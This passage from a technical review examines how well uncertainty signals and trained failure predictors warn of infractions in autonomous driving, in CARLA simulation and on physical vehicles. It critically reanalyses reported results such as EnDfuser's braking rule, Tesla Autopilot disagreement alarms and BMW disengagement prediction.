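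A more recent test used EnDfuser, the diffusion-based controller built by Wintel and colleagues. The car normally follows one of the 128 paths that EnDfuser samples for each frame. An optional safety rule sets the target speed to zero whenever the variance of the 128 planned speeds exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was 0.4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 metres per second.

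Wintel and colleagues tested the rule on two sets of CARLA routes: LAV, in towns absent from the training data, and Longest6, in familiar towns with denser traffic. The table gives infractions and timeouts per kilometre.

| | LAV, no rule | LAV, rule | Longest6, no rule | Longest6, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 76.4 | 78.1 | 62.6 | 61.9 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
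| Collisions with fixed objects | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Red-light violations | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Timeouts | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The paper's headline gain of "1.7%" is a difference of 1.7 points on LAV. That is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 4 to 5 points. Each figure averages 27 evaluations. If these were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.4 points. The evaluations come from only three trained networks, so the true margin could be wider, although comparing each network with itself might narrow it. The threshold was also the best of several tried on the same routes.

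Collisions with vehicles fell on both sets of routes. Red-light violations barely changed, as expected if the controller's uncertainty is low when it runs red lights. On Longest6, the extra timeouts cancelled the benefit of fewer collisions.

A car that brakes more often drives more slowly, which could reduce collisions by itself. Wintel and colleagues checked this by lowering EnDfuser's speed everywhere. The larger reduction, 1 km/h, raised the LAV score about as much as the safety rule did, but caused more timeouts. They conclude that the rule tends to brake the car in dangerous places. This is plausible, but the main evidence is the difference in timeouts, and the rule increased timeouts too.

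The paper reports that the variance exceeded 0.4, the threshold for braking, in fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 Longest6 frames, or fewer than seven frames. Braking for seven frames could hardly prevent several collisions. The intended figure may be a share of 0.001 (0.1%), which would be 700 frames, or 35 seconds of driving. Otherwise, most of the apparent improvement on Longest6 must be due to chance.

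Wintel and colleagues also inspected the 100 highest peaks in variance from one full Longest6 evaluation without the rule. High variance seems to be a much better sign of busy traffic than of crashes. Other road users were involved in 83 of the peaks, but only 7 included a collision, and another 9 included unsafe driving such as cutting off traffic. At the reported rate of 1.1 collisions with vehicles per kilometre, a full evaluation has nearly 60, so the 100 highest peaks coincided with only about one collision in eight.

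### Correcting the steering

A controller can also use a confidence estimate to change its output without stopping. Delavari, Khalil and Kwon (2025), in *CARIL*, trained a network with two outputs. One is a steering value, and the other gives probabilities for 11 ranges of steering. The software compares the two:

- If the most likely range has a probability of at least 90% and the steering value falls in or next to it, the car uses the steering value.
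- If the probability is at least 90% but the steering value lies further away, the car steers to a random value within the likely range, averaged over several draws.
- If the probability is below 50% and the entropy is high, the car keeps the original steering value.
- In all other cases, the software draws several values around the original steering value and averages them.

CARIL changes the steering much only in the second case, when one output is confident and the other disagrees with it. In the last case, when the network is unsure, the average should be close to the original steering value.

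The test covered three routes in one CARLA town, with ten trials per route, clear weather and braking disabled. Delavari and colleagues report up to 50% better path accuracy, but no infraction counts. The 50% refers to the largest gap between the driven and reference paths, which fell from an average of 11.6 to 5.7. Nearly all of the drop came from the route with two turns, where the gap without correction averaged 26 with a standard deviation of 36. Nine trials at about 14 and one at about 130 would produce those figures. The correction may have prevented one or two very bad runs, but there is little evidence that it improved ordinary driving.

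### Giving less weight to damaged sensor data

The clearest closed-loop gains come from a method that uses uncertainty before the controller plans a path. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) damaged camera images and lidar scans during training, for example with simulated mud, darkness or missing laser returns. Because the locations of the damage are known, the network can learn to assign those areas higher uncertainty. While driving, the controller gives less weight to uncertain areas and relies more on whichever sensor is less degraded.

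They compared it with TransFuser on Longest6 with damaged sensors. CARLA's infraction score starts at 1 and falls with each infraction.

| Damaged sensor | Infraction score, TransFuser | Infraction score, new method | Route completion, TransFuser | Route completion, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.40 | 0.51 | 85% | 91% |
| Lidar | 0.44 | 0.53 | 89% | 93% |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.47 | 77% | 87% |

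The car completed more of each route, so it did not avoid penalties by stopping early. Each gain in infraction score is roughly twice its standard error over three runs. However, the test faults came from the same list as the training faults, and it is unclear from the paper's main text whether TransFuser also trained on damaged images. If it did not, training on the faults could explain part of the gain.

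Tao and colleagues do not break the results down by infraction type or report any results for fault-free sensors. Their method also produces an overall uncertainty for the planned path, which they suggest as a safety signal but do not test as a trigger for braking. The experiment supports using uncertainty to handle sensor faults but provides little evidence about infractions that occur when the sensors work properly.

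### How long drivers need to take over

Most of the monitors tested in simulation warn one to three seconds before an infraction. The trained probe on recent CARLA controllers, for example, gave its first alarm about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds before the infractions it caught. Most drivers who are not already watching the road need more time than this to respond.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another, of 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds, perhaps because many of those drivers were trained and alert. Takeover times are also right-skewed,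 with some drivers needing far longer than the average.

Reacting is only the first step, since the car then has to stop. If it travels at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle, brakes at a constant rate $a$, and the driver needs time $t_r$ to react, the alarm must come at least

$$t_r+\frac{v}{2a}$$

before the car would reach the obstacle at its current speed. The table assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared and no delay in the automatic system.

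| Speed | Automatic braking | Driver who reacts in 1.14 s | Driver who reacts in 2.72 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s (29 km/h) | 0.7 s | 1.8 s | 3.4 s |
| 14 m/s (50 km/h) | 1.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.9 s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 2.5 s | 3.6 s | 5.2 s |

Even at 29 km/h, a three-second warning is too short for a driver with the average reaction time. Steering round the obstacle may take less time, but drivers do not regain full control at once. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) reports simulator experiments in which steering and speed took eight to ten seconds to settle after a takeover.

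The studies that Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over. An uncertainty signal that rises one second before a crash is too late for that. Lowering the threshold may make the alarm sound earlier, but it also produces more false alarms. Drivers may also mistake a correct but very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it.

### The cost of needless braking

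Automatic braking can use a one-second warning at city speeds, but every false alarm then slows or stops the car, which other drivers may not expect. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that hard braking by Zoox's automated cars had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. Zoox said its software may have wrongly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard, and it issued an update. The investigation covered only 258 vehicles.

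Needless braking is sometimes less harmful than this. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the same regulator closed its Tesla investigation because the demonstrated hazard was low. Neither case shows that model uncertainty caused the braking, but an uncertainty alarm connected to the brakes would create the same kind of risk.

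How much risk an intervention can acceptably carry depends on the alarm's precision. The earlier example with one dangerous case in a hundred had 2,772 false alarms and 73 correct ones, or about 38 needless interventions for each useful one. Even if every correct alarm prevented a crash, intervening would reduce total harm only if a needless intervention caused, on average, less than 1/38 of the harm of a crash. Easing off the accelerator could easily meet this condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway might not.

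Stopping to ask for help can also cause problems, especially when many cars do it at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The cars can treat these as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation first. So many requests arrived together that replies were delayed, which added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that stalled robotaxis could block emergency responders in a disaster. Waymo does not say whether model uncertainty triggers the requests. But an unfamiliar event could raise the uncertainty of every car running the same network, so false alarms across a fleet would not be independent.

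CARLA's driving score is a poor measure of these drawbacks. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tested controllers on scenes where the right decision was sometimes to stop and sometimes to continue. TF++ stopped at every gap that was too narrow in one group of scenes, yet had the lowest driving score of all the controllers, at 59.5. BridgeDrive scored 71.8 but made the right decision only 26% of the time. A braking rule could therefore lose points for correct stops, so tests of such rules should count correct and needless stops separately. Each test should also be repeated many times, because CARLA can give different outcomes even when the traffic uses the same random seed.

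## Evidence from physical vehicles

Few researchers have tested warning signals on physical vehicles, and each test covers only part of the question. The most careful test of an uncertainty signal used a one-sixteenth-scale model car. In the studies of full-size cars, researchers predicted disengagements, which are moments when a human driver takes over from the automated system or the system hands over control. Disengagements are a poor proxy for infractions.

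### A model car and its simulated twin

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a Donkey Car, an open-source model vehicle, with a simulated copy. Both drove round an 11-metre track with four bends at up to 1.4 metres per second. The team used three lane-keeping designs, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. They trained each design once on 30 laps of human driving in the simulator and once on 30 laps of the physical track, so the physical car and its simulated copy never ran the same network. All six networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

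The uncertainty signal was the variance across Monte Carlo dropout passes, with 64 passes per image in the simulator and 16 on the car. Over the 50 laps, the distributions of steering angles in the simulator and on the car were statistically indistinguishable. The car's position in the lane differed, and uncertainty was higher on the physical car. These effects varied in size between designs. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the team corrupted the camera images.

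| Design | Difference in lane position | Rise in uncertainty on the physical car | Rise in severity of failures on the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | Small | Negligible | 37% |
| Chauffeur | Large | Small | 29% |
| Epoch | Negligible | Large | 2% |

All the differences in lane position and uncertainty were statistically significant, but fifty laps contain more than 8,000 video frames, enough to make even a trivial difference significant. The effect sizes are more informative. Epoch had the largest rise in uncertainty, yet its lane position hardly changed and its failures became barely more severe. DAVE-2 had the smallest rise in uncertainty and the largest in severity. With only three designs, this mismatch could be a coincidence, and Epoch failed so often in the simulator that it had little room to get worse. Still, the results don't support the idea that extra uncertainty on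 a physical car measures extra danger. They do suggest that a threshold set in the simulator could produce many more false alarms on the road.

### Do the same tests fail in both settings?

For the second experiment, Stocco and colleagues applied 19 kinds of image damage, including blur, noise, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. With three designs, this gave 285 pairs of one-lap runs. They scored each run from 0 for a clean lap to 15 for permanently leaving the track in the first sector.

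The scores matched in 58% of pairs. The physical car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%. In another 36 pairs, the team added patterns designed to push the steering to one side. The scores matched in 56% of these, and the simulated car did worse in the rest.

Agreement between simulated and physical runs depended on how the images were degraded. Changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation made DAVE-2 fail in 8 of 15 simulated runs but 14 of 15 physical ones, whereas reduced image resolution caused five failures in each setting. Testing a monitor only in the simulator would therefore include too few failures caused by brightness, contrast and saturation changes.

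### Choosing which physical tests to run

Physical tests are slow, so Stocco and colleagues checked whether they could use uncertainty in the simulator to pick the ones worth running. They averaged the uncertainty over each of 86 tests that the simulated car had passed, then selected those with above-median uncertainty to run on the physical car.

| Design | Tests passed in the simulator | Failures on the physical car | Failures among selected tests | Safe tests selected |
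|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 37 | 16 | 14 | 4 of 21 |
| Chauffeur | 30 | 8 | 6 | 9 of 22 |
| Epoch | 19 | 1 | 1 | 8 of 18 |
| Total | 86 | 25 | 21 | 21 of 61 |

Skipping the 44 physical tests with low uncertainty missed only 4 of the 25 failures, whereas skipping 44 at random would have missed about 13. This is a more important result than the paper's headline that uncertainty halves the number of tests, because the halving follows entirely from setting the threshold at the median.

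Most of this success comes from DAVE-2. For Chauffeur, a random selection of the same size would catch at least six of the eight failures about one time in nine, and Epoch had only one failure to catch.

The paper's figure of 5% missed failures is 4 missed failures divided by all 86 tests, but those 4 are 16% of the failures. All four were severe, meaning that the car left the track and could not get back. The claimed saving of about 13 hours looks too high, because skipping 44 tests at the paper's own five minutes per test saves less than four hours. The 13-hour figure would fit if each design had 100 tests to choose from.

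A recall of 84% with a false-positive rate of 34% is useful for planning tests, but weak evidence that the signal could provide warnings on the road. The uncertainty was averaged over a whole run, so lead time could not be measured. It also came from the simulator's network, while a different network drove the physical car. The signal therefore seems to measure how hard a kind of image damage is for such networks in general, much as borrowed uncertainties did in the tests of uncertainty-weighted error. Selecting the strongest damage might have worked just as well, but the study does not report that comparison.

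### Why a disengagement is not an infraction

Human drivers usually take over before a full-size test car crashes, so researchers try to predict these takeovers, which are much more common than serious accidents. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes passive disengagements, which the system starts after detecting a fault or danger, from active ones, which the driver starts when the system has detected nothing. It argues against using the number of disengagements per mile to judge trends in safety.

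A takeover also prevents anyone from finding out whether the car would have hit something. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) treats disengagements as failures but acknowledges that some would not have led to a crash. A driver may take over because a gap feels tight, or to leave the motorway. *DRARL* (2025), a method for improving a driving policy after disengagements, first tries to filter out these "casual" disengagements. In one test, it correctly identified 2,221 of 2,400 frames as casual.

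Infractions can also happen without a disengagement. If a car rolls past a stop sign while its driver is looking elsewhere, the log contains nothing unusual.

In a passive disengagement, according to Kuhn, the system may hand over control because it is too close to another vehicle or because its confidence in detected objects is too low. A predictor of these events may therefore partly learn the system's existing alarm rules. Earlier notice of a handover would be useful to the driver, but it wouldn't help with dangers the system misses.

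### Disagreement with Tesla Autopilot

Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, tested an uncertainty signal on Tesla's first-generation Autopilot. They could not look inside Autopilot, so they trained a second network to reproduce its steering from video and measured how far the two disagreed. The data came from 420 hours of Autopilot driving in 16 cars. The alarm works as follows:

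1. Limit both steering angles to the range from −10 to +10 degrees, and divide by 10.
2. Take the difference between them in each frame, and add up the differences over one second (30 frames).
3. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds 10.

A total of 10 over 30 frames corresponds to an average difference of 3.3 degrees between the two systems. Neither the second network nor the disagreement score is trained on failures, although the team used recorded disengagements to choose the threshold.

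The recordings contain 6,500 disengagements, some started by drivers and some by Autopilot. The paper reports 90.4% accuracy in predicting them up to five seconds ahead. To measure this, the team sampled one-second windows evenly from disengagement periods and from other driving, then averaged the rates of misses and false alarms, which gave an error of 9.6%. The abstract incorrectly describes the 90.4% as the share of difficult disengagements predicted.

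If the false-alarm and miss rates were both 9.6%, roughly one alarm in five would be correct, because the disengagement periods make up only about 2.6% of the 420 hours. The alarm would also be on for nearly six minutes in every hour of uneventful driving.

The disengagement periods are a more serious problem because each one includes the second after the takeover, when the network's output is being compared with the driver's steering rather than Autopilot's. The driver may also have begun to turn the wheel slightly before the takeover. Fridman and colleagues don't break the accuracy down by time, so the real lead time is unknown. They also installed the system in a Tesla and drove it in rush-hour traffic. It responded in less than 200 milliseconds and seemed to give useful warnings, but they don't report how many hits or false alarms there were.

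### Disengagements of BMW test cars

Kuhn rebuilt the disagreement signal for BMW's prototype automated cars, but it did little better than chance. The cars had driven on city streets and motorways around Munich for six months with safety drivers and recorded 2,549 usable disengagements. Kuhn took the ten seconds before each disengagement and an equal number of random ten-second sequences of undisturbed driving, about 14 hours in total, and used a tenth of the sequences as test data.

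The comparison also included a deep ensemble of five steering networks, which measured uncertainty as the variance of their steering angles. Kuhn's own monitors are failure predictors trained on the recorded sequences.

| Monitor | Type | Accuracy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the car's steering | Uncertainty signal | 57% | 0.58 |
| Variance of five steering networks | Uncertainty signal | 63% | 0.64 |
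| Speed, acceleration and steering | Trained predictor | 78% | 0.85 |
| Camera images | Trained predictor | 84% | 0.92 |
| Motion, images and planned paths combined | Trained predictor | 89% | 0.96 |

(The bottom row uses a slightly different set of recordings, because the original set did not always include the planned paths.)

Seven seconds before a disengagement, the ensemble's variance predicted it no better than guessing, though the predictions improved as the disengagement approached. Also at seven seconds, the image predictor recognised more than 82% of the sequences that ended in a disengagement, and the combined predictor recognised over 86%, with a false-positive rate below 15%. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), a journal article on the same approach, reports over 85% accuracy at seven seconds with a false-positive rate of 20%, using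 only motion and images.

The trained predictors clearly did better, but neither uncertainty signal came from the system that was driving. The ensemble learned steering from about six hours of recorded BMW driving, and Kuhn treated the car's own software as a black box. Like the driving network of Hecker and colleagues, Kuhn's steering networks had no route information, so they may have disagreed with the car at junctions even when nothing was wrong. This may be one reason the disagreement signal worked so much worse in Munich than in the Tesla study, where Autopilot mostly kept to its lane. Another is that Kuhn left out the first second after the takeover.

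The trained predictors' scores also warrant some caution, because the cars drove more slowly before disengagements than in the random sequences. A predictor could therefore score fairly well by distinguishing busy junctions from open road. The journal article describes the image model as detecting "generally challenging situations such as crowded intersections". That would explain how the model can predict disengagements seven seconds ahead, even though they often depend on a sudden move by another road user.

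An alarm of this kind would also sound at junctions that the car handles well. A false-positive rate of 15% means nine minutes of alarm per hour of undisturbed driving. The cars drove in the same region for months, so the training and test sequences may show the same junctions. Comparing disengagements with successful drives through the same places would be a much harder test.

The planned paths are probably the most relevant input for end-to-end controllers, which often produce such paths themselves. The paths bent by about 25 degrees on average in undisturbed driving and by more than 45 in the four seconds before a disengagement. A simple classifier using only the bend and length of each path had a ROC-AUC of 0.72, and a network trained on whole sequences of paths reached 0.87. Both models were trained on disengagements, but the results show that a system's own plans can contain early signs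 of trouble on physical roads. Part of the effect may again come from junctions, where planned paths bend anyway.

### Takeovers by ordinary drivers

A driver's own movements can make takeovers look far more predictable than they are. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 162 hours of everyday driving by 150 people. The cars carried devices from comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance software openpilot. About nine in ten of the 1,793 recorded takeovers were the driver's choice.

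Each predictor used five seconds of data to estimate whether a takeover would follow within three seconds. In the easier version, the data included the brake, the accelerator and the force on the steering wheel. In the harder version, the team removed those signals and ended the data for each positive example at least one second before the driver acted.

| Version | Chance level of PR-AUC | PR-AUC of a standard decision-tree model | Best recall at one false alarm per hour |
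|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's actions visible | 0.12 | 0.48 | 28% |
| Driver's actions removed | 0.035 | 0.056 | 2% at most |

Larger models and up to a minute of earlier data barely improved results on the harder version. Dangerous situations may still be predictable, because people often take over for reasons that no road camera can show. But the result casts doubt on any takeover prediction that uses data from the last second or two before the takeover, including the 90.4% for Autopilot. Kuhn's results at seven seconds are harder to attribute to such late data, so they more likely come from recognizing difficult places.

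Wang and colleagues also tested predictions from openpilot's own deployed driving model, which outputs the probability of a disengagement at five future times. The model presumably learned these probabilities from recorded disengagements, so they are closer to a trained failure predictor than to an uncertainty signal. In the easier version, the highest of these probabilities had a PR-AUC of 0.29, compared with a chance level of 0.12. The decision-tree model scored 0.77 on the same data, but it used the driver's pedal and steering inputs, which openpilot's model may not have had.

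The necessary logs existed for only 26 routes, five of them in the test set. Removing the driver's actions left nine positive windows, too few for a reliable result. The test therefore shows a modest link between a deployed model's prediction about itself and takeovers on the road, but the study does not establish how many takeovers prevented an infraction.

### From CARLA to a full-size van

A controller trained in simulation can drive a full-size vehicle. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained one entirely in the CARLA simulator and moved it to a Ford E-Transit van in Madison, Wisconsin. Calibrating it for the van took about 30 minutes. The van followed other cars, avoided obstacles and handled stop signs.

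Moving the controller from the CARLA simulator to a van required two conversions. In CARLA, the controller had learned by trial and error from a complete overhead map of the scene, which a real vehicle doesn't have. On the van, separate software labels the parts of a front-camera image and projects them onto a similar map. A second component converts the controller's outputs into physical commands suited to the van. Without it, the same output would move the van differently from the simulated car, because vehicles differ in wheelbase, steering ratio, tyre grip and the delay before the steering and brakes respond.

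Huang and colleagues also derive a bound on how much the move can reduce driving performance. The bound does not cover the quality of warnings, which the conversion could make worse because it is meant to make real scenes look like the ones in training. If the labelling software misses a pedestrian, the map shows an ordinary empty road, and several copies of the controller would probably all drive on. A harmless flicker in the map could make their outputs differ. A monitor for such a vehicle would have to check the camera image and the labelling as well as the controller.

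### What changes on the road

Of the differences between simulated and real driving, sensor noise is probably the easiest to handle. If real images raise a controller's uncertainty uniformly, engineers can reset the alarm threshold using data from ordinary driving. But the noise varies with dirt, rain and low sun, so a threshold that works in June may produce constant alarms in November.

Delay is harder to remove, and it reduces lead time. Kuhn's predictors average their outputs over the last three seconds to suppress brief errors. If the raw probability jumps from 0 to 1, the average takes 1.5 seconds to reach 0.5, and a car travelling at 14 metres per second covers 21 metres in that time. A seven-second warning is long enough to allow for this delay, but the one- to two-second warnings seen in CARLA are not. Processing the images and applying the brakes also take time.

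Infractions are so rare that any warning is hard to test on the road. *Exiting the Simulation* (Chakra, 2022) cites an estimate that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and possibly hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. Testing a monitor takes less driving, but estimating event recall to within 10 percentage points still requires about 100 infractions. If a car commits one every 1,000 hours, that means 100,000 hours of driving with the monitor running, which is feasible for a company with a large fleet but not for a university team.

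After a software update, a trained predictor may still predict the old version's mistakes, and collecting examples of the new version's mistakes is slow, as BMW's six months of test drives show. An uncertainty signal comes from the current controller and may need only a new threshold, which is a practical advantage if the signal works at all. *BATON* cannot show how well a trained predictor survives an update, because every series of software versions in its test data also appears in its training data. Developers could test this by comparing an unchanged predictor's hits and false alarms before and after an update.
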